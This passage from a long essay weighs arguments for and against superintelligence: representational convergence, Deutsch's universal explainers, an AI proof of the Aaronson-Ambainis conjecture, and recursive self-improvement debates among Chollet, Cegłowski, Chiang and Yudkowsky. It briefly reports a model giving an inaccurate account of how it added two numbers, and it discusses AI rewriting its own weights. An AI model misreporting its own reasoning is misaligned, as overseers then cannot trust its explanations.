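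Many advocates argue that capable minds with very different goals would nearly all seek resources and power, because these help with almost any goal. Gyges points out that this is a claim about structure in the space of minds, and reasonably asks why they don't look as hard for structure that would help us. The claim may still be correct, since it rests on the usefulness of resources and power and not on the number of possible minds, but anyone who makes it has accepted that we can sometimes generalise about minds very unlike our own.

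### Where trained models fall

Belrose also asked whether concepts might converge when different AIs learn from similar data, much as unrelated animals evolved similar eyes. Researchers have tested this by comparing the internal workings of different networks.

A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The same position in the list can stand for different things in different networks, so you can't compare two networks' lists directly. You can compare which items have similar lists within each network. For example, if both networks give a photograph of a spaniel a list similar to those for photographs of other dogs, their representations of the spaniel are alike in that respect.

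Huh and colleagues used this method in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones had more similar representations. Better language models also had representations more like those of vision models, even though one kind had learned from text and the other from pictures. Huh and colleagues proposed that capable networks are all converging on the same representation of reality. However, the similarity between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and they said they didn't know whether that was high.

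Later tests have both supported and challenged the idea. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a system that translates one text model's representations into another's without seeing the same sentence in both. Its best translations had a similarity of 0.92, again out of 1, to the second model's actual representations. This would hardly be possible if the models organised language in unrelated ways.

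Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the earlier evidence was misleading, because larger networks tend to get higher similarity scores even when their representations aren't really similar. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure, but networks still matched in which items they placed close together, including across text and pictures.

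So trained models are not scattered throughout the space of possible minds. But many of them learned from much the same data, which may explain some of their agreement, and AIs trained on different data might end up in other parts of the space. Agreement also doesn't limit how capable an AI can be. Two doctors can group diseases in the same way although one is far better at diagnosing them.

How close models are to people depends on what you compare, and in ordinary conversation they can be very close. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and a model, then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular sort of human character, people chose it 73% of the time. Without that instruction, they chose it 36% of the time. The weights were the same in both cases, so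 a humanlike manner is partly a role that a model can take up or drop.

Models also pick up human errors. People often accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers, because they know the conclusion is true. But the argument is invalid, since dogs also need water and are not flowers. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning*, found that several language models were also influenced by whether a conclusion was believable.

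However, training on text alone doesn't make a model a good stand-in for a person. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, further trained a language model on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people had made in psychology experiments. It then predicted new participants' choices better than the original model did, and better than psychologists' specialised models in nearly every experiment. The extra data would have added little if ordinary training had already made the model think like us.

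Two minds can give the same answer but work it out differently. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how one of Anthropic's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children are taught to do. It had apparently learned that explanation from people's writing, while developing the method it actually used during training.

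Training that rewards correct proofs instead of imitation can make models less like us. Moshkovitz's remark about "alien craziness" in the unique games proof suggests that some of the results are already very different from human mathematics.

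## Whether any mind could exceed humans in kind

People may be able to learn even a very strange proof. Some sceptics think people will be able to learn anything an AI ever discovers. They accept that humans differ in kind from other animals, but believe humans have already crossed the last threshold, so that later minds could be faster or know more but could not be of a higher kind. The idea comes from the theory of computation, where there does seem to be a last threshold.

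### The last threshold in computing

Suppose a machine has to recognise strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, such as aabb and aaabbb but not aaabb. It reads each string once, from left to right. Its only memory of what it has read is its current internal state, which is one of a fixed number. Computer scientists call such a machine a finite automaton.

No finite automaton can check, for strings of every length, whether a run of a's is followed by an equal number of b's. If a machine with ten states is tested on strings of one to eleven a's, restarting each time, at least two of the strings must leave it in the same state. Suppose these are the strings of three and seven a's. If three b's are then added to each, the machine must give the same answer for both, but it should accept aaabbb and reject aaaaaaabbb. A machine with a million states fails in the same way on longer strings.

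A Turing machine, the imaginary computer that Turing described in 1936, can do it. It also has a fixed number of states, but it can read and write on an unlimited tape. After checking that no a comes after a b, it crosses off one a, then one b, and repeats. It accepts the string if the a's and b's run out together.

There are levels in between. A finite automaton with a stack of plates can add a plate for every a and remove one for every b, so it can compare the two numbers. But that uses up the plates, so it can't then check that the same number of c's follows.

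Nobody has found a way to build a machine that can compute more than a Turing machine can. Later computers are much faster than earlier ones, and quantum computers are faster still at some tasks, but a Turing machine could compute anything they can, given enough time. Mathematicians can define stronger machines, for instance by adding an "oracle" that always gives the right answer about whether a program will stop, but nobody knows how to build an oracle. The belief that physics allows no stronger machine is therefore well supported, but it hasn't been proved mathematically.

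### Dogs and slow motion

Aaronson applied this to AI in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a response to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. He thought that superintelligent AI was compatible with the known laws of physics, but doubted that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He argued that someone might equally expect to find computers as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata, and we know that this expectation is wrong. He granted that people who thought ten thousand times faster than we do would be impressive, but said that we could still understand the history they made "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

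A machine running at ten thousand times human speed does as much thinking in one day as a person does in about 27 years. Someone who spent a fifty-year career following that thinking in slow motion would get through less than two days of it. Aaronson's argument is compatible with nobody ever keeping up with such a machine, because he argues only that no single part of its thinking would be beyond us.

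Aaronson has since changed his mind about other things. In 2008 he guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia. In *On being wrong about AI*, he admitted that he should have taken the possibility of faster progress more seriously. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he added that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge civilisation would face in our lifetimes. But someone can agree that AI has arrived early and matters enormously, and still believe that people could understand its ideas given enough time.

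The 2008 argument's weak point is that it is an analogy. We can prove what finite automata can't do because we know exactly what it means for a machine to compute something, but nobody has an equally exact account of understanding. The sceptic needs another premise to get from "no machine can compute more" to "no mind can understand more".

### Universal explainers

Deutsch tried to supply one in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argued that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can come to understand anything that can be understood. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that computers, or pencil and paper, can make up for a lack of speed or memory. If we lack something that no tool could provide, he argued, then part of the world is closed to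 explanation, and he considered believing that no better than believing in the supernatural.

He guessed that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think as generally as people do, would be a person. He admitted there might be other levels of universality, but he knew of no good argument for them, and in humans the relevant abilities seem to have arrived in a single jump.

Deutsch repeated the argument in a 2025 podcast interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*. He said that brains, chess programs and language models are all on the same level when considered as hardware. A person can imitate a Turing machine by mental arithmetic, so we have at least its power, and nothing has more. The programs differ, and he thought nobody yet understands, even in principle, what kind of program an AGI would be. A very fast AGI would just be an AGI with a fast computer, and a human can have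 a fast computer too.

Deutsch said that language models had roughly doubled his speed at writing, but he called the direction they are going in "almost the opposite" of AGI. Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, reports the same view from one of Deutsch's talks. Deutsch gives the example of a gardener, who has no fixed idea of what the garden should be and works it out while gardening. Someone adding 357 to 753, by contrast, knows in advance what counts as success. Deutsch thinks that people create knowledge as the gardener does, by finding problems and guessing at explanations, and that language models don't do this at all.

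It is hard to say what would change Deutsch's mind. He told the interviewers that the sign of AGI would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, not something in a machine. However, The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he accepted a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Deutsch would be convinced if a future GPT-8 solved the problem of quantum gravity and could tell the story of why it chose that problem and how it solved it.

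This standard is easier because a machine could meet it before anyone had a theory. It also depends on whether the story is true, and it may not be. When a model added 36 and 59, for example, its explanation did not match the method it had used.

In his reply to Rees, Deutsch overlooks a third possibility, that an explanation might be entirely natural and still be too big for a person to take in, even with tools.

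### What pencil and paper can't do

In online discussions of AI, people often defend a similar view without relying on Deutsch's theory of explanation. They say that a jump to "universal learners" happened somewhere between honeybees and humans, and that there are no further jumps to come. On their view, a person can use a notebook or a laptop to handle a concept too large for working memory. Some add that even an ordinary person is closer to the best possible mind than to a honeybee.

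One reply is that an ant's nervous system, given enough memory, might also be able to compute anything computable in principle. Defenders answer that you can teach a person, but not an ant, to follow any program. This is a sensible answer, but it shifts the argument from what hardware can compute to what a mind can learn, which Turing's results don't cover.

Another problem is that a Turing machine has an endless tape, but no brain or computer does. Strictly speaking, both are finite automata with an enormous number of states, and for each there is a string of a's and b's too long to check. Using paper extends the limit, but the supply of paper is finite too. The sceptic can fairly answer that an AI is also finite, so it would differ from us only in having more memory. But the guarantee that one machine could do whatever another could depended on the endless tape. Without it, a larger mind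 might well understand things that no smaller one can.

In another interview with Deutsch, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host Dwarkesh Patel doubted that people can easily expand the memory and speed of their brains. Notes are a poor substitute for working memory because you have to read them back. Suppose you have written down 1,000 facts, and the solution to a problem becomes obvious once you think of the right three together. There are about 166 million sets of three. Going through them at one set a minute, eight hours a day, would take almost 950 years. People don't search that blindly, but a mind that could hold all 1,000 facts at once might not have to search at all.

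Carrying out a computation is also different from understanding it. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need about 6,300 years to do the roughly 200 billion operations a large language model uses to produce a single word fragment. They would end up with the same fragment as the model but, like the man in Searle's Chinese room, would probably have no idea why it was the right one.

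Deutsch distinguishes the two, since he says that an AGI would need a special kind of program. But in an interview for Sana, he gave a good example of the gap between them. Grover's algorithm is a quantum method for finding one item in an unsorted list. For a list of a million items, it needs about 800 looks, whereas an ordinary computer needs half a million on average. Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, can prove line by line that the algorithm works, but he said that he still has no intuition of *why* it works. He may get one eventually, but for now he has a complete proof without the kind of understanding that he thinks people can always reach.

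### Where universality begins

Patel also asked Deutsch whether everyone can explain what the smartest people can. Patel cited a survey of adult literacy that put between 21% and 24% of Americans in the lowest band, who he said can't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether the theory of universal explainers would be refuted if these people couldn't learn quantum computing either.

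A survey like this measures what people can do now, and doesn't show that they couldn't learn. The result may reflect poor schooling, or that someone is still learning English. But nobody has shown that every healthy adult could learn quantum computing, given enough time and a patient teacher. Most of us have given up on some subject, and we can't be sure whether another hundred years would have helped.

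If some people are universal explainers and others aren't, there would have to be a line between them, and two people just on either side of it could learn almost exactly the same things. That looks like a difference in degree by Adler's test of whether there are intermediates. If the capacity to understand comes in degrees, we have no reason to think that the cleverest humans have all of it.

If instead everyone is a universal explainer, Deutsch differs from a student who fails physics only in things like speed, memory, knowledge and interest. These differences were enough to decide which of the two helped to found quantum computing, though the sceptic calls them mere differences in degree and says that an AI could exceed us only in these. If an AI exceeded Deutsch by as much as he exceeds the student, the fact that all three were minds of the same kind would give us little reassurance.

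It is also possible that we are at an intermediate level, like the machine with the plates. That machine can handle any number of a's and b's if its stack is tall enough, but its perfect record with them is no evidence that it could handle c's. Likewise, our success in explaining the world so far is no evidence that we can explain everything. Deutsch would say that this is another appeal to the supernatural, but c's are beyond the machine without being supernatural.

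None of this shows that there is a level above ours. It would also be hard to give an example of an idea that no human could understand, since we would have to understand it to describe it. At most, we could hope to see outward signs of such an idea, such as a prediction that keeps coming true although nobody can work out why.

### Speed and quality

In 1993, Vinge distinguished a mind that differs from ours only in being faster, which he called weakly superhuman, from something stronger. To illustrate that speed can't close every gap, he imagined a dog's mind that runs very fast for a thousand years and never has a human insight. He added in passing that the result might be different if somebody first rewired the dog's mind.

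The example is convincing about dogs, but both sides can use it. An advocate will say that some other mind may exceed ours as ours exceeds a dog's. A sceptic will say that there is only one threshold, which humans have crossed and dogs have not, and that a human mind running for a thousand years would get a great deal done.

Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. He estimated that a copy of a human mind running at ten thousand times normal speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The sceptic's argument from universality doesn't rule out a speed superintelligence. At most, it rules out a quality superintelligence whose thoughts we couldn't understand even if they were slowed down.

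But a mind can be better than ours in quality without crossing any threshold. For example, one way to calculate the determinant of a 20 by 20 grid of numbers is to work out all 2.4 quintillion products, which would take a computer 77 years at a billion products a second. A computer ten thousand times faster would still need nearly three days, while the schoolbook method takes the original computer a few millionths of a second. Both methods give the same answer. The better one saves far more time than the faster computer does, even though a person can learn it in an afternoon.

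Differences in reliability can have a similar effect. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. Someone who gets each step wrong 5% of the time, independently, will complete the plan about once in 170 attempts. Someone who gets each step wrong 0.1% of the time will complete it in about nine attempts out of ten. The second person is only more careful than the first, but can do things the first can't do in practice.

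For many purposes, a large enough difference in degree matters as much as a difference in kind. Imagine a game of chess in which you have four minutes for each move and an equally skilled opponent has a month. You would probably understand all of your opponent's moves if you studied them afterwards, but you would still lose. For the question of whether people could control or compete with a machine with this kind of advantage, losing matters more than being able to understand the moves afterwards.

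Deutsch pointed out that thinking faster does not always help, because an astronomer who needs three years of data from a satellite has to wait three years however fast they think. He accepted that in pure mathematics, someone who thinks ten times as fast will get ten times as much thinking done. He added that people can already get this advantage by using faster computers. That is only partly true, because a person with a faster computer gets the answers sooner but still reads them at the same speed.

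### The Aaronson-Ambainis proof

In 2026 an AI system proved a conjecture that specialists had failed to prove for 17 years, and other specialists then learned the proof. The case is useful because it separates the ability to find an idea from the ability to understand it.

Aaronson and the computer scientist Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture in 2009 to help determine when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), by the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), illustrates the problem with a computer that has to answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of 0s and 1s. An ordinary computer reads one bit with each look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many positions at once. If the string is known to contain a repeating pattern, a quantum computer may need exponentially fewer looks. Aaronson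 and Ambainis asked whether this could also happen with random strings, which hardly ever have a pattern.

To show that it can't, it is enough to show that an ordinary computer can estimate how likely the quantum computer is to answer yes, without using many more looks. Earlier researchers had proved that this probability is always a polynomial in the bits of the string. If the quantum computer uses T looks, no term in the polynomial multiplies more than 2T bits together. PSI gives a small polynomial of this type as an example:

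f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Each x is a bit, either 0 or 1. If you could read only one bit to estimate f, the best choice would be x₄, because it makes the most difference. The *influence* of a bit is the squared change in f when you flip that bit, averaged over all possible strings. Here it is 0.25 for x₄, 0.02 for x₁ and x₂, and 0.01 for x₃.

The conjecture was that, unless the polynomial is almost constant, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v ÷ d, however long the string is. Here v measures how much the polynomial varies, and d is the largest number of bits multiplied together in a term. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bit, work out what is left of the polynomial, and repeat until what is left hardly varies. It then has a close enough estimate of the answer. The number of bits it reads grows only as a fixed power of T, so the quantum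 computer's advantage on random strings can't be exponential.

PSI's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. The proof builds on already published ideas. Four specialists who had proved a special case in August studied it and told PSI that it brings everything together "in a rather magical way". PSI announced the result on 6 November. Two days later, Aaronson (2026) recommended the specialists' exposition of the proof in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. PSI had told him about the proof several weeks earlier, but he had not yet understood it, and remarked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture.

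This fits Aaronson's argument of 2008 well. Specialists who couldn't find the proof had no great trouble understanding it, so people had the capacity to follow it and lacked only the discovery. Aaronson also thinks people would very likely have found a proof themselves given some more years. If so, the AI's advantage here was mainly speed.

But it is weak evidence about minds far above ours. The model had learned from human mathematics and used human ideas, so specialists should be able to follow it whether or not a higher kind of mind is possible. Dogs understand some of what people do, but that doesn't show they could understand the rest. Proofs are also unusually easy to share, since every step has to follow from earlier ones. An AI's judgement about which company to invest in might not break down into steps like that.

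When OpenAI released its 372 results in October, Aaronson wrote that people appeared to have understood almost none of them so far. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) expected that the solutions that followed in November might take years to understand. Just reading the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take a person more than a year and a half at one line a second, eight hours a day.

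Such delays don't show that we have reached a limit, because human proofs can take years to absorb too. Experts spent about three years checking Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which he posted in 2002 and 2003. If people still couldn't understand an AI's proof after fifty years with AI tutors, that would be better evidence against Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers. Even then, Deutsch could say that they needed more time. A claim about what people can understand *in principle* sets no time limit, so it is almost impossible to refute. It also tells us very little about what anyone will understand in practice.

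Deutsch could also say that PSI's system was not an AGI, because PSI chose the problem and the goal was as well defined as in an arithmetic problem. By his standards, that may be right. But the system found an explanation that Aaronson and his colleagues had missed. A machine therefore doesn't have to be a person, in Deutsch's sense, to outdo people at work he would call creative when they do it.

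## Whether human learning and progress predict machine self-improvement

In step 4 of the argument for superintelligence, machines that can outdo people at creative work use that ability to improve AI, and the improved machines do the research better still. Sceptics doubt that this would lead very far, because people have studied, invented things and taught one another for thousands of years without causing an explosion of intelligence. Advocates reply that human progress is a different kind of process.

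### Weak and strong self-improvement

In 2002, Yudkowsky defined weak self-improvement as a process in which the improver, meaning whatever makes the changes, stays about as intelligent as before. This was true of natural selection while our ancestors' genes changed, and of the human brain while knowledge accumulated. In strong self-improvement, the improver also becomes more intelligent, as a seed AI would by improving its own design. Yudkowsky thought nothing in nature works this way.

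The division depends on counting only the brain as the improver in human culture. A scientist with calculus, a microscope and colleagues who challenge her ideas can discover things that nobody with the same brain could have discovered in 10,000 BC. If the tools and colleagues are part of the improver, civilisation has been upgrading its improver for a long time, and culture starts to look like a strong case. The same difficulty arises with AI, where the improver could be a model, a model with its tools, or the company that trains it. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is.

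Human culture grew exponentially because a powerful improver worked on a growing stock of knowledge, whereas a seed AI would start with a very weak improver that gets better. This difference supports Yudkowsky's conclusion that the human record sets neither a minimum speed for machines' early self-improvement nor a maximum speed for their later self-improvement. He warned that "we cannot rely on exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core".

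For the later stages, Yudkowsky asked whether each improvement an AI makes to itself would reveal enough new opportunities for it to make the next. Suppose an AI makes itself 5% better, and each improvement reveals another that is half as large. The gains then shrink toward zero and add up to about 10%. If each improvement instead reveals another just as large, the gains never stop. Yudkowsky said he didn't know which would happen.

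### A model of the feedback

A simple equation makes the disagreement easier to see. It is an illustration, not a forecast or a fit to data. Let I be an AI's ability, starting at 1, and suppose that the AI improves itself at the rate

dI/dt = I^a

The left side is how fast the ability is rising. The exponent a stands for how much extra ability helps find the next improvement.

| a | First doubling (1 to 2) | Second doubling (2 to 4) | First ten doublings together |
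| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 62 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | just under 1 |

When a is 1, an AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. When a is 0.5, the AI has to become four times as able to improve twice as fast, so each doubling takes longer than the last. When a is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The equation then gives infinite ability at time 1, which is impossible, so something would have to slow the process down before that.

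The AI improves itself in all three rows, so all three are strong self-improvement. In human culture, if brains stay the same and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to existing knowledge, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. Such a weak process can therefore grow exponentially, while a strong one with an a of 0.5 falls further and further behind it. The difference in kind allows the feedback but doesn't determine a, and the argument for an explosion needs a high a.

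Programmers fit into the model as a constant, p, added to the right-hand side. If p is 1, a is 1 and the AI starts at 0.01, the programmers account for 99% of the progress. Someone who watched only this stage would see almost no self-improvement, whatever happened later.

### Brain surgery

The sceptics' simplest analogy is Cegłowski's remark that he can't make himself a great neurosurgeon by operating on his own brain. In his talk on Idle Words, he added that a sudden takeoff requires a feature of the AI's algorithm that somebody can keep optimising to make the AI better at improving itself. He thought there might be no such feature, because AI seems as densely interconnected as brains.

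*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (MIRI, 2017) treats the ability to modify oneself as one of the obvious ways people and AIs might differ. A person who discovers a better way to build neurons can't put the new ones in their own head. But suppose an AI discovers that it can do some of its multiplications by shifting binary digits, much as we multiply by ten by adding a zero. It can patch its own code, restart and run faster, or build a "child" from a copy of the code.

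The reply is right that a computer file is easier to reach than a brain inside a skull, so the human case is poor evidence that an AI can't change itself. But the example is weaker than it sounds, because the patched AI has the same thoughts as before, only sooner. It also doesn't address the point about interconnection, since developers can't find the part of a model that is good at AI research, just as Cegłowski can't find the part of his brain that is good at surgery.

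Gradient descent improves a whole neural network without anyone having to locate a particular skill in it. Natural selection improved brains in a similar way, and they were densely interconnected long before they were clever. So interconnection rules out improving a mind by replacing a single self-contained part, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of the field on a Chinese business news site, describes a method called Self-Rewriting, in which a model edits its own weights directly. A model with 27 billion weights gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen, and kept improving for eight rounds in a row. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image test from 7% to 70%. Smaller models either did not improve or got worse.

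That shows that a machine can do what Cegłowski can't. But the gain is modest, and nobody has shown that a model can train itself this way in general. The smaller models' failure fits Yudkowsky's expectation that a weak AI would be bad at improving itself.

### Childhood

Cegłowski also pointed out that even the cleverest people are born helpless and need years to learn to cope with the world. More intelligent animals tend to take longer to do this. He granted that an AI might develop faster than a child, but not obviously much faster, because things in the real world happen over seconds or longer, and the first AI would have only humans to talk to. He thought it might need decades of human care.

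Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot and later a brain researcher, had made a similar argument, which *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes. He thought that intelligence is mostly experience and training, and that machines would have to be trained in each field, which takes time.

*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* replies that machines can pool experience. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years has about 100,000 consultations. Britain's National Health Service has that many every 3.6 hours. An AI that learned from a year of its records would have the equivalent of about fifty thousand years of one doctor's practice.

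The arithmetic is right, but the comparison overstates the machine's advantage. A record contains only what the doctor wrote down, which leaves out most of what the doctor saw. Pooling records also doesn't make outcomes appear sooner. Finding out whether a drug prevents strokes over ten years still takes ten years, although a million patients will give a more reliable answer than a hundred.

MIRI's other example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In its reply, MIRI guessed that AlphaGo had played about as many games as Lee, though it was two years old and he was 33. That guess is much too low, because DeepMind generated about 30 million games of AlphaGo against itself for just one part of its training. A person playing ten games a day would need more than eight thousand years to play that many. AlphaGo needed far more experience than a human player, and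 got it quickly because a computer can play Go against itself much faster than people can play.

So the difference between children and machines blocks Cegłowski's inference where a machine can practise in simulation or learn from records, as it can with Go, mathematics and much of programming. It doesn't block the inference where the machine must wait for slow processes in the world. This matters a good deal for AI research, because testing an idea about training often means training a model, which takes time and chips.

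The ease of copying an AI also helps the advocate. Every new doctor has to go through childhood and medical school, but developers train a model once, over some months, and can then run as many copies as they have chips for. Even if an AI took twenty years to learn what it needed, its copies would not have to repeat the process.

### Brains and their surroundings

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, who created the popular neural network library Keras, argued that a brain is only one part of a larger system, which includes a body, an upbringing and a culture. He wrote that children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence, and that a clever person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". Chollet inferred that you can't make an AI more and more intelligent by tuning its brain alone, just as you can't get more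 out of a factory by speeding up one conveyor belt.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary explanation for the human mind's dependence on upbringing. A species can evolve to depend on something that has always been present in its surroundings. Our visual system, for example, needs light in infancy to develop properly because babies have always had light. If one child in ten had grown up in total darkness, we would probably have evolved to manage without it. Children have also always had other people around them, so there was no selection pressure for a mind that could develop without them, but this doesn't show that such a mind is impossible.

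This reply is a good undercutting one, because it gives a reason for the human limit that need not apply to a machine. Yudkowsky's positive evidence is that AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go. This evidence is narrower than he made it, since the rules of Go supplied a complete world to practise in, and biology and politics have no such rulebook. Language models fit Chollet's picture better, because they learn from the writing of an entire civilisation and would be useless without it. But they absorb that writing within months, and Chollet's argument requires the surroundings to slow learning down as well as make it possible.

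Yudkowsky made the same distinction with a coin. Suppose you know nothing about how a coin is biased. An old rule, due to Laplace, tells you that after M heads and N tails you should put the chance of heads on the next toss at

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2).

Before any tosses, this rule gives the probability of heads as one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151 ÷ 227, or about 67%. The rule needs some experience to be useful, but a couple of hundred tosses are enough to get close to the true figure. The fact that a mind needs experience doesn't tell us whether it needs a lot or a little, or whether getting it will be slow or fast.

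Chollet also argued that if brains were what mattered, people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, yet most of them lead fairly ordinary lives. Yudkowsky answered that even Einstein did not have a brain a hundred times larger than other people's, or one that ran ten thousand times faster. The gap between the cleverest human and the average one is small, so the careers of clever people are weak evidence about what a much larger gap would do, even if that gap is only one of degree.

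### Civilisation and bottlenecks

The rest of Chollet's case doesn't depend on human brains and is harder to rebut. He argued that it took billions of people and thousands of years of accumulated tools to get as far as AI, and that a single AI, like a single person, couldn't build something more intelligent than itself. Cegłowski made much the same point by imagining Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, where they would need centuries to make a chip.

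Yudkowsky replied by citing Garry Kasparov's 1999 victory over thousands of people on an online forum, who were led by four chess masters. Combining a thousand brains evidently doesn't produce a mind a thousand times as good, because people can exchange ideas only through the narrow channel of speech and writing. So one very capable AI might get further than its number of "brains" suggests. MIRI replied to Cegłowski that a rack of computers could hold whole villages of Einsteins, and that anything one learned would pass to all the others.

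These replies work better for ideas than for things. Neither Kasparov nor an AI in a data centre has to make his own chips, and an AI that wanted better ones would need the same factories as everyone else. (At present, models don't automatically pass on what they learn on the job, either.)

Chollet's most general argument is about bottlenecks. He accepts that systems can improve themselves, but in an interview clip, *François Chollet*, he says that this usually doesn't end in an explosion "because no system exists in isolation", so improving one part turns another into the bottleneck. In the essay, he gives familiar examples of self-improving systems that haven't exploded, such as factory robots that make better factory robots and investments that earn more money to invest.

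Chollet is generalising about systems, and an AI lab is a system, so a difference in kind between brains and machines does not answer his argument. Yudkowsky had to argue the point directly, and did so in three ways.

He correctly noted that a nuclear bomb is also a feedback loop, in which neutrons release more neutrons, and that it explodes quickly. But this example shows only that feedback loops vary in speed.

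He also appealed to the world economy, which has kept growing exponentially because people find ways around each bottleneck. This refutes Chollet's claim that such systems can't grow exponentially in practice. But an economy that grows 3% a year takes 23 years to double, which is too slow to call an explosion. In the model, this growth corresponds to a = 1 with a very long unit of time.

Finally, he asked what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of 50. He thought that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times faster would speed it up by a factor of five at most. Although these are guesses, he concedes in making them that other inputs limit progress. In both cases, the speedup is at least 95% smaller than the thousandfold increase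 in the one input.

Chollet's evidence about science is the most awkward for the advocate. He claimed that physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, although far more people were working on it. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history but blamed human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect inside a single AI. He may be right. But if more and more scientists make discoveries at the same rate, the obvious explanation is that discoveries are getting harder to make, and they would get harder for an AI too. To dismiss this evidence, an advocate needs to show that human limitations, rather than the difficulty of the science, kept progress from speeding up.

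### Clever people and compilers

In a 2021 *New Yorker* article, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", the science fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined a person with an IQ of 300 and asked why we should expect that person to be able to raise the IQ of others from 300 to 350. Very clever people have never found a way to make anyone much cleverer. Chiang saw no reason to expect a program as intelligent as a person to do any better at improving itself.

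*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply by a programmer, objects that a large step can be broken into small ones. Getting from 300 to 350 sounds impossible, but getting from 300 to 301 might not, and fifty such steps would be enough. This assumes that the steps don't get harder. If the first gain is one point and each later gain is half the one before, the total never reaches 302.

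The reply's other point is better. You can't attach a second brain to your own, but you can give an AI more computing power. Developers have found that larger models trained with more of it are generally more capable, and they don't have to understand the resulting network. For trained models, computing power has therefore worked quite well as the kind of "intelligence knob" that Chiang scorned people for supposing minds have.

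In 2002 Yudkowsky had offered an argument that doesn't use an analogy. Suppose people build an AI and improve it until it is roughly as intelligent as they are. It would be odd if that AI could never learn to do what they had just done. This answers Chiang's question about IQ. Nobody knows how to make people cleverer, but engineers make AI more capable every few months, so an AI with the engineers' abilities could do that too. It would need their chips and their budget, and perhaps thousands of copies of itself to replace the staff. But it doesn't follow that the AI would do the job faster than they did.

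Chiang's second example is the compiler, a program that translates the code programmers write into instructions a chip can carry out. A good compiler makes the translated program run faster, and it can also translate its own code. Suppose an old, clumsy compiler translates the code of a new, better one. The new compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly itself. If you then use it to translate its own code, you get a compiler that also runs fast. Doing this again gives you an identical copy, because the compiler applies the same tricks to the same code, so a person has to think of a new trick to improve it further.

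Yudkowsky had used compilers to make the same point in his 2002 paper. He ranked them lowest among his stages of self-improvement because they apply a fixed set of routines and then stop. He and Chiang agree about compilers but disagree about whether an AI would be like one. Here the difference between ordinary programs and trained models does block the inference from compilers to AI, because a language model can think of new tricks and a compiler can't. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute reports that AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some research projects. But an inventive AI can also run out of ideas, so Yudkowsky's question about the ladder still applies.

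Chiang did believe in one kind of recursive self-improvement. *Until Its Time Comes*, another reply, mostly agrees with him that it happens "at the level of human civilization as a whole" and not in individuals. People invent tools such as writing and mathematics, and use them to invent better ones. This account again raises the question of what counts as the improver. It also describes how AI improves today better than the idea of a lone seed AI does.

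### How AI improves in 2026

AI companies still get better models mainly by training new ones. They collect or generate more data, buy more chips, and run many experiments to find better methods. AI helps with nearly all of this work. According to AISI, AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

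虎嗅网 proposes a useful test for self-improvement. The system has to keep the change, and the changed system has to take part in the next round of improvement. A model that gets a better answer by thinking for longer fails the test because the model itself does not change.

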